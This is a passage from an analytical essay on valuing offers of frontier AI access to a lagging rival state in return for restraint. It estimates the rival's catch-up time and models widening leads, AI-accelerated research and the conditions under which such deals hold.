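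The backward-looking lag is especially misleading when the leader speeds up. Mowshowitz wrote of Kimi K3 that the gap was fewer months than before, "but the months are denser now." Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, scored 160 on the ECI. Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174 by November, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. That 14-point gain took five months, when a gain of that size had recently taken a year.

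Kimi K3 is more than 18 points behind Fable 5.2. If it were still China's best model, China would need about 16 months to close that gap at 14 points a year, even though Kimi K3 was only about five months behind when it came out. Sixteen months is probably too long, because Kimi K3.1 Pro has presumably narrowed the gap and Epoch revises old scores by a point or two when it recalculates the index. The difference between the two estimates is still a good reason not to treat the latest headline lag as T.

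China might also speed up, for instance if its developers used AI to do more of their research. A steady rate is a reasonable starting assumption over a few months but a poor one over several years.

### What the rival would still have after refusing

China's past progress used American help, some of it unwilling. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, a post about whether the United States could safely slow down, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) divide Chinese capabilities into home-grown and US-derived. The home-grown part comes from domestic chips, talent and data. The US-derived part comes from smuggled chips, distillation, spying, researchers returning from abroad, help from American models, and training environments (simulated tasks on which a model practises) bought from American suppliers.

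They want to know what the gap would look like if American companies slowed down. Valuing an offer of access requires a similar estimate of how fast the rival would progress if it refused and the leader then cut off some of this help. Suppose US-derived help supplies a share s of the rival's yearly progress, and the leader can stop all of it. The rival then progresses at 1 − s times its old speed, so a wait of T becomes T/(1 − s). A seven-month wait would rise to 10.5 months if s were a third and to 14 months if s were a half.

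Nobody has a good estimate of s. Distillation has received the most attention, and tilmanr and Schaeffer single it out because it plausibly has a large effect and is relatively fixable. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens, Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap* that American agencies have accused six Chinese companies of training on American models. Analysts told Osmonbekov that this wasn't the only explanation for China's progress. Chinese companies have also learned to do more with less computing power.

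One way to look for the effect of distillation is to see when Chinese progress sped up. Using the Artificial Analysis index, scaling01 found that Chinese developers had been improving faster than American ones since some time between August and October 2025, despite having less compute. Large-scale copying could explain this, but so could several other factors that scaling01 lists. Catching up may be easier than leading, because the leader has already shown which methods work. Developers may have tuned their models to the index's tests. And scaling01 looked at the two fastest-improving Chinese companies, whose bets may just have succeeded. On the ECI, the American lead wasn't shrinking.

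The difference in resources is so large that something must be making up for it. Epoch AI calculated that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Interconnects attributes much of Kimi K3's success to competent work on data, algorithms and other known ingredients. If that's right, s may be fairly small, and a crackdown on distillation would lengthen the wait by only a few months. But Moonshot could have done all that work well and still saved time by copying.

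Experts also disagree about how much export controls on chips can extend the lead. In comments on DeepSeek V4 published by the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, one contributor argued that fully closing the loopholes in the controls would create a lead "measured in years, not months". Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* implies that the controls have already been tried and failed to preserve the lead. By its account, the gap fell from 12–14 months to two or three while the United States was steadily tightening them.

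The Asia Society's point is a good reason to doubt that one more round of controls would greatly change the race, but it is weaker evidence about a complete cut-off, because chips have got past the controls so far. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, described trade data suggesting that smugglers had moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia. The gap might also have closed faster without controls. And a gap of two or three months is far below the eight months that CAISI measured in spring 2026, so part of the apparent narrowing may come from comparing figures from different methods.

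A cut-off belongs in the estimate only if the leader would impose it after a refusal. If distillation would continue because American companies can't stop it, the rival's past speed is the right one to use. Even after a cut-off, the rival would keep the chips it had imported and the models it had trained on American outputs, so its progress might take a while to slow.

The wait could also be much shorter than any trend suggests. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can take it overnight by distilling models or stealing weights and research secrets. Parrack adds that American developers aren't on track to protect themselves against a determined state. If the rival stole a model's weights, its wait for that model would fall close to zero.

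### Having the model and being able to run it

A rival country that matches the leader's best model may still lack the chips to run many copies of it, so it would get less work done with an equally good model. It can therefore take the rival several months to match the model but several years to get the full benefit.

The United States leads China by much more in compute than in models. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, a ratio of about seven to one. Parrack puts the ratio at about nine to one and describes this as a lead of several years, compared with a few months in research. He argues that even if the two countries had equally good models, the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers.

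More efficient models would help China to some extent. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 cost less to run than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, with costs from 53% lower to 41% higher. Nearer the frontier, China seems to compare less well. Kimi K3 is very large, and Mowshowitz notes that Moonshot tested it at maximum effort, which usually means generating far more text per task than the leading American models do in similar tests. A benchmark score is worth less to a country short of chips if reaching it takes several times as much computing.

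How much the shortage matters depends on what the rival wants to do. Searching a few important programs for security flaws might need only a modest number of chips, so the wait for a good enough model would be the main constraint. Giving every office worker an AI assistant would need an enormous number. For a use like that, the rival should estimate both when it will have the model and when it will be able to run it at the scale it wants. Without the deal, it gets only part of the yearly benefit, b, between those two dates.

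Compute also affects the first wait, because developers use chips for experiments. Parrack estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. That figure is rough, and Chinese developers have so far stayed closer than it would imply, perhaps because following is easier than leading.

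### Working out a low, middle and high case

With so many uncertain inputs, a single figure for T would be false precision. A range takes only a little more work:

1. Name the exact capability on offer, including whether the rival can already buy it.
2. Measure how far behind the rival is in that capability today, preferably on tests that developers haven't seen.
3. Divide the gap by the rival's recent rate of progress.
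4. Reduce that rate for any help that the leader would really cut off after a refusal, and repeat the division.
5. Estimate separately when the rival would have enough chips to use the model as widely as it wants.

The table applies steps 2 to 4 to an offer of general access to the best American model in late May 2026. The gaps are Epoch's average of 8 points for open-weight models and the two ends of its 90% interval. In the low case, the rival keeps all its American help and improves as fast as Zhipu AI, the quickest Chinese developer in scaling01's estimates. The other two cases start from 14 points a year and subtract a quarter or a half, which are guesses at how much a cut-off would remove.

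| Case | Gap in ECI points | Rival's progress after refusing, in points a year | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7 | 16 | 5 months |
| Middle | 8 | 10.5 | 9 months |
| High | 11 | 7 | 19 months |

The low case is close to the estimates that Interconnects and Mowshowitz made after Kimi K3. The high case falls within the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes tighter controls would secure. By late 2026 the same method might give longer waits, because the American frontier had advanced quickly. If the offered model were Claude Fable 5.2 and China's best model were still Kimi K3, the middle case would be about 21 months, although Kimi K3.1 Pro should have shortened that.

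The catch-up time could fall outside the table's range. The rival might steal the weights next month, or it might never get enough chips to catch up. Each possibility needs its own probability, however rough, because even a small chance of never catching up can account for most of an offer's value.

Step 4 should use the cut-off the rival expects, because the offer's value to the rival depends on the rival's own estimate. Chinese planners who think they can get around new rules on distillation will base their estimate on their old rate of progress.

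### Signs that the estimate is wrong

Parts of the estimate are easy to check as new models come out. The 90% interval for when Moonshot would reach an ECI score of 161 ran from 7 November 2026 to 22 February 2027. If Moonshot still has no model with that score by the end of February, its progress has been slower than the trend implied, and other waits calculated from that trend are probably too short. If a Chinese company passes the score well before an offer's low case, the estimate for that offer was too long.

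A widening gap between public and private test results is another warning. When a new Chinese model ties with American ones on the benchmarks its developer chose but falls well behind on CAISI's unpublished tests, the headline lag understates the real lag for most serious uses. The measured lag can also grow suddenly when an American company starts selling a model it has used privately for months, even though neither country's AI capabilities changed that day.

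The best test of the US-derived share, s, would be an effective cut-off of distillation. If American companies blocked most distillation and Chinese models kept improving at the same rate for a year, then s was small and the catch-up times in the table's middle and high cases were too long. A sharp slowdown would suggest that s was large. Either result would be hard to interpret if chip smuggling or export rules changed in the same year.

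## Adjust for benefits that are renewed or that compound

For a short wait, the constant-benefit formula comes to roughly bT. It assumes the rival has none of the benefit until it catches up and all of it afterward. That suits a capability with a single use, such as breaking into a kind of system that weaker models can't. It doesn't suit general access to a frontier model, because the rival's own models improve during the wait and the leader's model adds less each month. The leader's models improve too, so the offer's value depends heavily on whether it covers the new ones.

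### One-off transfers and rolling access

Suppose the frontier rises by g points a year on Epoch AI's capability index, and the rival is T years behind and improving at the same rate. The rival's best model is then gT points below the leader's. Let v be the value of each point to the rival per year.

With a one-off transfer, the rival gets today's frontier model and nothing later. On the first day that model is gT points better than its own. The rival's progress then wears the advantage away, until after T years nothing is left. The advantage averages half of gT over a period of T years, so the transfer is worth

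½gT²v in total

With rolling access, the rival always has the leader's newest model, and its own best would always be gT points worse. The access is therefore worth

gTv a year, for as long as the lag lasts

Halving T halves the yearly value of rolling access but cuts the value of a one-off transfer to a quarter, because the advantage from the transfer starts half as large and disappears in half the time.

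The table uses Epoch AI's figure of 14 points a year for g. The last column applies a 5% annual discount rate. The one-off column applies none, but discounting would lower even its largest entry by only about 3%.

| Catch-up time | One-off transfer, total | Rolling access, per year | Rolling access for five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 months | 0.6v | 4.1v | 18v |
| 7 months | 2.4v | 8.2v | 36v |
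| 14 months | 9.5v | 16v | 72v |
| 2 years | 28v | 28v | 124v |

For a rival seven months behind, five years of rolling access is worth about 15 times as much as a one-off transfer. Rolling access also suits long concessions much better, because the benefit recurs for as long as the concession lasts. The rival should make a five-year concession in exchange for a one-off transfer only if it would lose less than about 0.5v a year. For rolling access over the same five years, the limit is 8.2v a year.

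Both formulas assume steady progress, but models arrive in jumps. By Epoch AI's scores, the best Chinese model was 8.9 points behind the best American one on 15 July 2026. The next day Moonshot announced Kimi K3, and the gap fell to 5.2 points, which cut the yearly value of rolling access by about two-fifths. Such jumps should roughly average out over a five-year deal, but in a six-month deal one release could determine whether signing was worthwhile for the rival.

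The value of both benefits also depends on the pace of progress. Epoch AI found that models without the step-by-step reasoning introduced in September 2024 had improved by only 6 points a year. At that pace, a seven-month lag makes a one-off transfer worth 1.0v and rolling access worth 3.5v a year. If the two sides improve at different speeds, the one-off transfer is worth v times the square of today's gap in points, divided by twice the rival's yearly progress. The leader's future speed doesn't affect that value, but it largely determines the value of rolling access.

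A constant v is the weakest assumption, because one extra point might let a model do a job that no earlier model could, while the next ten might add little that the rival wants. The formulas also assume that the rival has enough chips to use either model equally widely and that it keeps its own programme going. A rival that shut down its programme in return for five years of rolling access would be about 78 points behind when the deal ended, instead of 8, and would have to count that loss as part of the concession.

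### Whether a short lead can become permanent

The valuation so far assumes that the delay has no lasting effects once it ends. The most serious objection to this is that a few months' lead might never close. A leader could use the time to build better AI, earn more from it, buy more chips and pull further ahead. Without the offer, the rival would then stay behind permanently, so early access would be worth far more than a few months' benefits.

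In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a study for the American research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) worked out the conditions under which this would happen. The model has a leader and a follower whose AI can replace human workers in any job. It measures how far the leader is ahead in the quality of its technology (x), how widely its economy uses AI (z) and the hardware available to run it (h). Some versions also include a gap in other capital, such as factories. The gaps are differences in logarithms, so an x of 0.7 means that the leader's technology is about twice as productive as the follower's.

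The leader begins with an outside advantage lasting 3 to 24 months. After that fades, and while hardware is plentiful, two equations govern the gaps:

yearly change in x = λx·x + β·z

yearly change in z = λz·z + ρ·x

The two λ terms are the rates at which a gap grows or shrinks on its own. They are negative when imitation and the spread of knowledge help the follower catch up, and at −0.14 half of a gap disappears in about five years. β measures how strongly wide use improves a country's AI by providing data and experience, and ρ measures how strongly better AI leads to wider use.

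If both λ terms are negative, the lead closes when λx·λz is larger than β·ρ and widens when it is smaller. For example, if each gap would shrink by 20% a year on its own, λx·λz is 0.04, and the lead widens once β and ρ are both above 0.2. Sytsma calls this the development flywheel.

The lead also widens if λx is positive, which means that better AI directly speeds up the improvement of AI. This is often called an intelligence explosion. The third way the lead can widen is through investment. When hardware limits how widely each side can use AI, the leader can spend its extra income on more hardware, use more AI, learn from that use and earn still more. Let μ be how strongly extra income raises hardware investment, and λh the rate at which the hardware gap would change on its own. If capital adjusts quickly, this loop widens the lead when β·μ is larger than λx·(λh + μ). For example, if both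 gaps would otherwise shrink at 20% a year and μ is 0.1, the lead again widens once β passes 0.2.

When one of these conditions holds, even a small lead grows. Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with different parameter values. When investment responded quickly, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years in 46% of runs with a three-month head start and 62% of runs with a 24-month head start. Under the constant-benefit formula, the shorter head start would be worth about an eighth as much as the longer one. The length of the head start mostly affected how extreme the gap became, and the lead closed in 20% to 24% of runs regardless of its length.

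Those percentages depend on the ranges Sytsma chose for the parameters, so they are not probabilities, and Sytsma doesn't present them as forecasts. Sytsma drew λx uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about five-eighths of the runs assumed from the start that AI improvement reinforces itself. Those runs account for 96% of the hundredfold gaps. For β and ρ, which determine whether the flywheel operates, Sytsma used the full range from 0 to 1 because there is no evidence to narrow it.

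A lead that widens can also stay small. In the runs where the lead widened but didn't reach 100-fold, the leader's income after 20 years was on average only about 30% higher. For the runs that did reach 100-fold, a shorter article, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, gives a median time of about 10 years with an intelligence explosion and 14.5 years without one, though some took as little as three.

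### What an offer is worth if the lead is widening

In the earlier example with a benefit of 100 a year, permanent access was worth 2,000 to a rival that could never catch up and 57 to one that would catch up in seven months. It would be a mistake to value every offer at 2,000 just because the lead might be widening. To be worth that much, an offer has to stop the lead from widening, which a one-off transfer may not do.

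Sytsma's flywheel example shows why. Both λ terms are −0.2, and β and ρ are both 0.9. If hardware limits are ignored and the leader starts equally far ahead in technology and in use, the combined gap doubles every year. If the leader hands over its current technology, the technology gap x falls to zero but the usage gap z is unchanged, so the combined gap halves. This delays the gap's growth by only one year, because the leader still uses AI more widely and learns more from it, which returns the gap to its old size within that year.

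Rolling access works much better in the same example. It holds x at zero, so nothing widens the gap in use, which shrinks at 20% a year and halves in three and a half years. The possibility of a permanent lead is therefore a strong reason to give up a lot for rolling access, but a much weaker reason to do so for today's model. That possibility also makes the end of the deal dangerous, since the lead could start widening again once access stopped.

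The rival could also slow the leader down. Sytsma simulated a follower that waits until the leader's income is five times its own and then restricts the leader's supply chains, hardware and frontier research. The strongest restrictions prevented a hundredfold gap in 93% of the cases without an intelligence explosion, but in only 12% of those with one. A rival that can impose such restrictions therefore has a better fallback than permanent inferiority, unless there is an intelligence explosion.

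### AI that speeds up AI research

Until recently, people could only speculate about whether λx is positive. The best evidence now is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 of its staff. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on tasks with clear answers.

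A Chinese news article, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), reproduces the main chart. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, its models gained about 15 points a year until October 2025 and about 29 a year afterwards, a ratio of 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. They now expect an AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

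If the frontier rises by 29 points a year, a seven-month lag amounts to 17 points instead of 8. If both sides move at that speed, rolling access is worth 17v a year and a one-off transfer is worth 4.9v. Each month of lag is then worth about twice as much, which a negotiator who considers only the length of the lag would miss.

The gap widens if only the leader speeds up. If the rival continues at 14 points a year while the leader gains 29, the gap grows by 15 points a year, from 8 to 38 after two years. Rolling access over those two years is worth about 46v, compared with 16v if the gap had stayed at 8 points. A one-off transfer of today's model is still worth only 2.4v, because the leader's speedup doesn't change when the rival will pass that model.

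Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why doubling the pace of AI progress takes so much help from AI. Progress comes partly from larger training runs and partly from better algorithms. If only the algorithms speed up, they must improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall rate. Finding better algorithms also takes experiments, which need chips. If researchers and experiments matter equally, making algorithms improve two or three times as fast requires researchers to work four to nine times as fast. Each discovery also makes the next one harder, so Cotra thinks the required speedup for researchers may now be about 10 times. Anthropic's staff informally put it at about 12.

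A rival with access to the leader's models might get some of this help for its own research, and those gains could outlast its wait. Suppose access makes the rival's progress 25% faster for seven months, which by Cotra's reasoning would require its researchers to work roughly twice as fast. The rival would end up about two points ahead of where it would have been without access. If it kept that advantage, it would gain another 2v every year, and after 14 months this would exceed the 2.4v from a one-off transfer. The 25% is invented, and the advantage would shrink if a rival further behind found it easier to catch up. But a negotiator who leaves out research use could easily undervalue the offer by half.

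### Reasons to doubt that the lead will last

METR's estimate of 1.9 is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when other developers' models are included (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR thought the drop might be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

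The acceleration may also be narrower than an overall index implies. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration on three measures that focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answers. A rival that wanted better medical advice or diplomatic analysis shouldn't assume that the value of a month has doubled.

Rivals can also steal a leader's secrets. Lifland and colleagues expect that if an American company soon trains an AI that outperforms human researchers, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and perhaps the weights. Theft lowers Sytsma's λx. The highest value Sytsma gives for λx depends on the assumption that a quarter of the leader's software speed-up stays out of the follower's reach, and better spying would reduce that share. Anthropic evidently takes the danger seriously, since it redacted most of the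 evidence that METR found most informative and described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI ..."

Imitation may also get stronger as the gap grows, because a follower far behind has more to copy. Sytsma acknowledges that adding this effect to the model would make the gap very large but finite, instead of unlimited. History supports the case for imitation, since Britain's lead in machinery and America's in semiconductors both eroded. *Decisive Economic Advantage* counters that a follower can match the leader's models but still use them less widely and have less hardware. The large American lead in computing power gives this argument weight.

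Bottlenecks outside software could slow the leader down, because experiments need chips, and chips need factories and electricity. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that Anthropic would have had good reason to buy more research compute as AI made its researchers faster. Counting that compute reduces AI's share of the acceleration from 80% to less than half. In Tadepalli's formula, software progress depends on labour to the power 0.55 and research compute to the power 0.45. By this formula, the American lead in compute would keep American research faster even if both sides had equally helpful AI.

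So a shortage of chips can slow both sides and still favour the leader. It narrows the lead only if the leader can't pay enough to get the chips it needs. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, shows how fast the money for this was growing. The combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in the first months of 2026. These figures support the part of Sytsma's third route in which AI income pays for hardware. They don't show how much the extra use then improves the models, which β measures.

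METR found no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop research from accelerating further. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding, so outsiders can't check it. Bottlenecks in the wider economy are more plausible. In Sytsma's main model, AI can replace people completely. If many jobs still need a person, each additional AI worker adds less, and a wide gap in AI use produces a smaller gap in income.

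The most important reason for doubt is that the rival can accelerate too. Chinese developers can also use AI for research, and they will soon have models as good as those that sped up Anthropic. If their acceleration comes seven months after the leader's, the gap grows from 8 points to 17 and then stops growing, while the lag in time stays at seven months. The rival is worse off, because each month of lag now represents more progress, but it hasn't fallen behind permanently.

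### When to use the delay formulas

The formulas for a temporary lag are a reasonable guide if the gap in points has been steady or shrinking for about a year, the rival speeds up within months of the leader, and the rival has enough chips to use what it builds. For a model with one narrow job, the constant-benefit formula is enough if doing the job a few months late causes no lasting harm.

Those formulas don't work for rolling access if the gap keeps growing through several releases on each side, especially if the rival's own rate of progress stays flat. They also don't work if the leader turns its AI income into hardware that the rival can't match, even while their models score about the same. In either case, the valuer should estimate how the gap will grow each year and value access over a fixed period. Permanent access may have no sensible total value, because if the gap grows by 10%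 a year and the discount rate is 5%, each year's benefit adds more to the total than the last.

Developers' safety thresholds offer an early warning. Cotra describes one that Anthropic crosses when its models improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra thinks the company has already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that models from July 2026 had already crossed a related early-warning threshold. Thresholds like these measure only the leader's speed, so a valuer needs equally good information about the rival.

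In December 2026, the simple formula is still adequate for a one-off transfer that the rival won't use for AI research. For rolling access over several years, the calculation should give substantial weight to the possibility that the gap will widen, because Anthropic's acceleration is well supported and nobody has shown a matching one in China. The next few Chinese releases should help show whether China has accelerated too. If its best models start gaining nearly 29 points a year, it has. If they continue at about 14 while the American frontier keeps its new pace, the gap is widening by more than a point a month.

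## Check that both sides would sign the deal and keep to it

A deal can fail even when the offer is valuable to the rival. The rival may want more than the leader will give, or the leader may be so far ahead that it sees no reason to give anything. If both sign, one may still do better by cheating later. The catch-up time affects all these risks.

### A closer rival asks a higher price

A shorter catch-up time makes early access less valuable and also means the rival will want more in return for signing. The rival's own programme is worth more to it because success is nearer and it has less left to spend.

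Suppose again that the capability is worth 100 a year (b) and the discount rate r is 5%. The rival spends 40 a year (d) on its programme until it catches up. If it ends the programme for good, it gives up

P = (b·e^(−rT) − d(1 − e^(−rT)))/r

The first term is the value of having the capability from year T onwards, and the second is the spending the rival avoids. To replace what the rival gives up, the leader would have to provide access for the length of time in the last column of the table.

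| Catch-up time | Value of early access | Value of the rival's programme (P) | Years of access needed to replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 57 | 1,920 | 64 |
| 2 years | 190 | 1,730 | 40 |
| 5 years | 442 | 1,380 | 23 |
| 10 years | 787 | 900 | 12 |

A rival ten years from catching up would break even with 12 years of access, but one seven months away would need 64 years. No government can credibly promise access for that long.

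Companies face a similar problem when a competitor might invent its own version of their technology. In *Deterrence by market sharing*, Gallini (1984) considered an established firm and a newcomer that could research its own, possibly better, production method. The established firm may do better by licensing its existing technology, because a licence gives the newcomer less reason to do the research. But the licence has to leave the newcomer at least as well off as the research would. Suppose the research costs 30 and brings a profit of 100 if it works. With a 40% chance of success, the research is worth 10 to the newcomer, so a licence worth slightly more than 10 should stop it. If the chance rises to 80%, the licence has to be worth more than 50.

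Gallini and Winter (1985), in *Licensing in the Theory of Innovation*, studied firms that choose their own research and can license the results. Licensing creates gains in their model because firms can replace inefficient production methods and avoid wasteful research spending. A rival close to success has little research spending left to avoid. They also found that the possibility of licensing sometimes encourages research in a two-firm market, so a leader can't assume that an offer to share will make its rival do less research.

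### Both sides need something to gain

Political scientists have modelled deals in which a state stops working on nuclear weapons in return for concessions. In *The Theory of Butter-for-Bombs Agreements*, Spaniel (2019) assumes that two states bargain repeatedly, with no fixed end, and that one of them can pay to build weapons that would strengthen its position later. Spaniel finds that the other state needn't offer anything if it can credibly threaten a preventive war, or if building costs so much that the first state wouldn't do it anyway. Otherwise, it offers concessions "commensurate with the value of the program", and the first state accepts at once.

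The state that accepts the deal has a reason to keep to it. According to Duck of Minerva's *Explaining Butter for Bombs Agreements*, that state gets a better outcome in every period and avoids the cost of building weapons. The other state keeps paying because its partner would start building if the payments stopped. Both sides share the money saved by not building weapons.

Spaniel's result means that an AI leader must offer more when the rival's programme is worth more, and the table shows that value rising as T falls. A close rival is already building, so its threat to continue is easy to believe, and the leader can't expect restraint without offering something in return.

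*Economic Origins of War and Peace* (Coe 2012) presents a model by Coe and Muhammet Bas with nearly the opposite assumptions. Building costs nothing and war is expensive. In each period, the stronger state either attacks or makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer on the issues in dispute. The weaker state can develop nuclear weapons in two stages, and luck determines when it completes each one. The stronger state gets only patchy intelligence about this work.

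Once the weaker state is known to be in the last stage, a deal must meet two conditions. The stronger state must be willing to go to war without one. Otherwise an agreement wouldn't save either side anything, and there would be no gain to share. The weaker state must also have more to lose from cheating than to win:

(q + m(1 − q))·C ≥ q·D

Here q is the chance that the weapons programme succeeds in a given period, and m is the chance that the stronger state detects a programme that hasn't yet succeeded. C is the two sides' combined losses from war in each period, and D is how far nuclear weapons would shift the odds of winning a war. The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat. The left-hand side is the largest penalty the stronger state can threaten, multiplied by the chance that it learns of the cheating.

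These conditions set a lower and an upper limit on the catch-up time. Suppose the stronger state has a 90% chance of winning now and a 60% chance after its opponent gets the bomb, so D is 0.3. War reduces each side's payoff by 0.05 a period, so C is 0.1, and a benefit loses 5% of its value with each period of delay. With perfect monitoring, a deal can hold only if the programme would take at least three periods on average. With a 60% chance of detection, the minimum rises to a little over four. If the programme would take more than about 25 periods, the stronger state prefers to tolerate it, and no deal is possible.

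Coe thinks of a period as three months to a year, so the lower limit in this example is between nine months and three years. The inputs are illustrative and concern nuclear weapons, so we can infer little about AI from that range. But the example does show that better monitoring can make up for a short catch-up time only up to a point. If the catch-up time here is below three periods, even perfect monitoring fails, because the rival can succeed before the penalty outweighs the prize.

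Spaniel's assumption that building is expensive fits frontier AI better than Coe's assumption does, because training and chips cost so much. This helps a leader, since the money saved by not building can pay for a deal even if neither side would ever fight. But the saving is small when the rival has nearly finished building.

Bas and Coe extended their argument in *Give peace a (second) chance* (2018). They again find that a deal requires the prospect of a costly conflict. Deals are most likely when a weapons programme is rudimentary or seems close to success. Sanctions can be enough to enforce early deals, while late ones rely on the threat of immediate conflict. Even so, late deals have to be more generous, and a state that expects a generous late offer will refuse an early one and keep building. They tested these predictions against the history of nuclear deals and found support.

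This strengthens Justen's warning about states speeding up before they bargain. The leader would like to secure restraint early, while it can offer less in return, but the rival has no reason to agree early if it expects a better offer later. To get an early deal, the leader would have to convince the rival that no better offer is coming, which is hard because the leader will want to make one once the rival is close to catching up.

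A close rival's promise may also be less credible. According to a 2018 chapter from the Carnegie Endowment, each technical step towards a bomb makes it harder for a state to promise convincingly that it will stop. Its bargaining position is therefore strongest in a "Goldilocks zone", well short of a finished weapon. The Arms Control Association's *The Art of a New Iranian Nuclear Deal in 2025* gives a reason. After the United States left the 2015 nuclear deal in 2018, Iran learned to run advanced centrifuges and enrich uranium to near weapons grade. It could give up the equipment but not the knowledge, so it could rebuild its programme much faster than before. AI researchers who have worked out how to train a frontier model would keep that knowledge too.

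Being close to catching up also has dangers for the rival. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability* (2026) describes how the ability to build a bomb quickly might have deterred Iran's enemies in 2023–25 but could also invite a preventive attack. If a rival in AI feared something similar, such as harsh restrictions on its chips, it might accept a deal worth less than its programme.

### When the leader doesn't know the rival's price

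Both sides can gain from a deal and still fail to agree, because the rival knows its own progress better than the leader does. Stanford FSI's *Bargaining Over the Bomb*, a summary of a talk by Spaniel, reports that when a state is unsure of its rival's ability to build nuclear weapons, its best offer to the rival may leave some chance that the rival builds them anyway.

Suppose a deal is worth 200 to the leader. The leader thinks there is an 80% chance that the rival would accept 50, and a 20% chance that the rival is closer to success and would want 150. If the leader offers 150, the rival always accepts and the leader gains 50. If it offers 50, it has an 80% chance of gaining 150, or 120 on average. The leader therefore does better on average with the lower offer, even though the rival will refuse it one time in five. But the rival refuses when it is closer to success, which is probably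 when the leader most wants its restraint.

### A model of sharing discoveries in return for restraint

The models so far treat the leader's side of the bargain fairly simply. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a draft marked preliminary, includes the leader's temptation to stop sharing as well as the rival's temptation to keep racing. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear technology and checks that they aren't building bombs.

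Two states accumulate discoveries in basic AI, and the leader starts some number of discoveries ahead. Each period proceeds as follows:

1. Each state decides whether to do research, which costs 1.
2. Each state that did research has some chance of making a discovery and some chance of causing an accident that harms both.
3. Any new discovery at the frontier may turn out to be transformative AI, a breakthrough that ends the race. Nobody knows in advance how many discoveries it will take.
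4. If the race continues, the state with more discoveries decides how many to share.

A discovery that only the leader has gives it a benefit of α in every later period. Once both states have it, each gets half of α. Sharing a discovery therefore moves half its benefit from the leader to the rival. The first state to reach transformative AI gets a benefit in every later period, and the other pays a cost. The main example uses these values:

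| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| δ | Worth today of a benefit of 1 in the next period | 0.95 |
| ν | Chance that one period's research leads to a discovery | 0.4 |
| θ | Chance that a frontier discovery is transformative AI | 0.1 |
| λφ | Expected harm to each state, per period, from accidents in one state's research | 0.25 |
| α | Total benefit per period from one discovery | 0.9 |
| τ | Winner's benefit per period after transformative AI | 1 |
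| κ | Loser's cost per period after transformative AI | 4 |

The product λφ combines the harm from an accident (λ) with its probability (φ).

Without a deal, both states race until one of them wins. Even a rival with no chance of winning keeps researching, because the expected benefit of basic discoveries exceeds the cost of the research. Half of α from the next period onwards has a present value of 8.55, so a 40% chance of getting it is worth 3.42. The research costs the rival 1, plus 0.25 in expected losses from accidents.

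Under the deal, the rival does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the rival one older discovery, so the gap stays the same. The leader keeps its last discovery, which turns out to be transformative AI. If the leader ever fails to share or the rival ever does research, both race from then on. The leader is guaranteed to win, and the rival gets a growing stock of knowledge without paying for research. Both suffer fewer accidents because only the leader is trying out new technology.

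### Why only a middle-sized gap works in the example

Stafford and Trager find that the rival refuses the deal if it is one discovery behind. If it is two behind, both states agree. If it is three or more behind, the leader refuses.

The next table shows how much each state gains by keeping the deal instead of racing, calculated from the model's rules. The unit is the cost of one period's research, and a negative number means the state prefers to race. Each figure is the value at the start of the first period the choice affects.

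| Gap in discoveries | Rival's gain, κ = 4 | Leader's gain, κ = 4 | Rival's gain, κ = 1 | Leader's gain, κ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4.1 | 3.3 | 2.5 | −1.2 |
| 2 | 2.2 | 0.8 | 5.9 | −1.7 |
| 3 | 5.8 | −0.5 | 7.8 | −1.9 |

The rival's chance of winning the race explains most of the pattern. If both states race, the rival reaches transformative AI first about 35% of the time when it starts one discovery behind, 24% when it starts two behind and 17% when it starts three behind. At one discovery behind, the rival's chance is too good to give up. As the gap grows, the rival loses less by stopping, and the leader gains less from getting it to stop.

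The leader is always somewhat tempted to cheat, because an unshared discovery is worth more to it than a shared one. At a gap of one or two, the risk of losing the race outweighs the temptation. At a gap of three, the risk is small enough that the leader would rather keep its discovery and let the race start.
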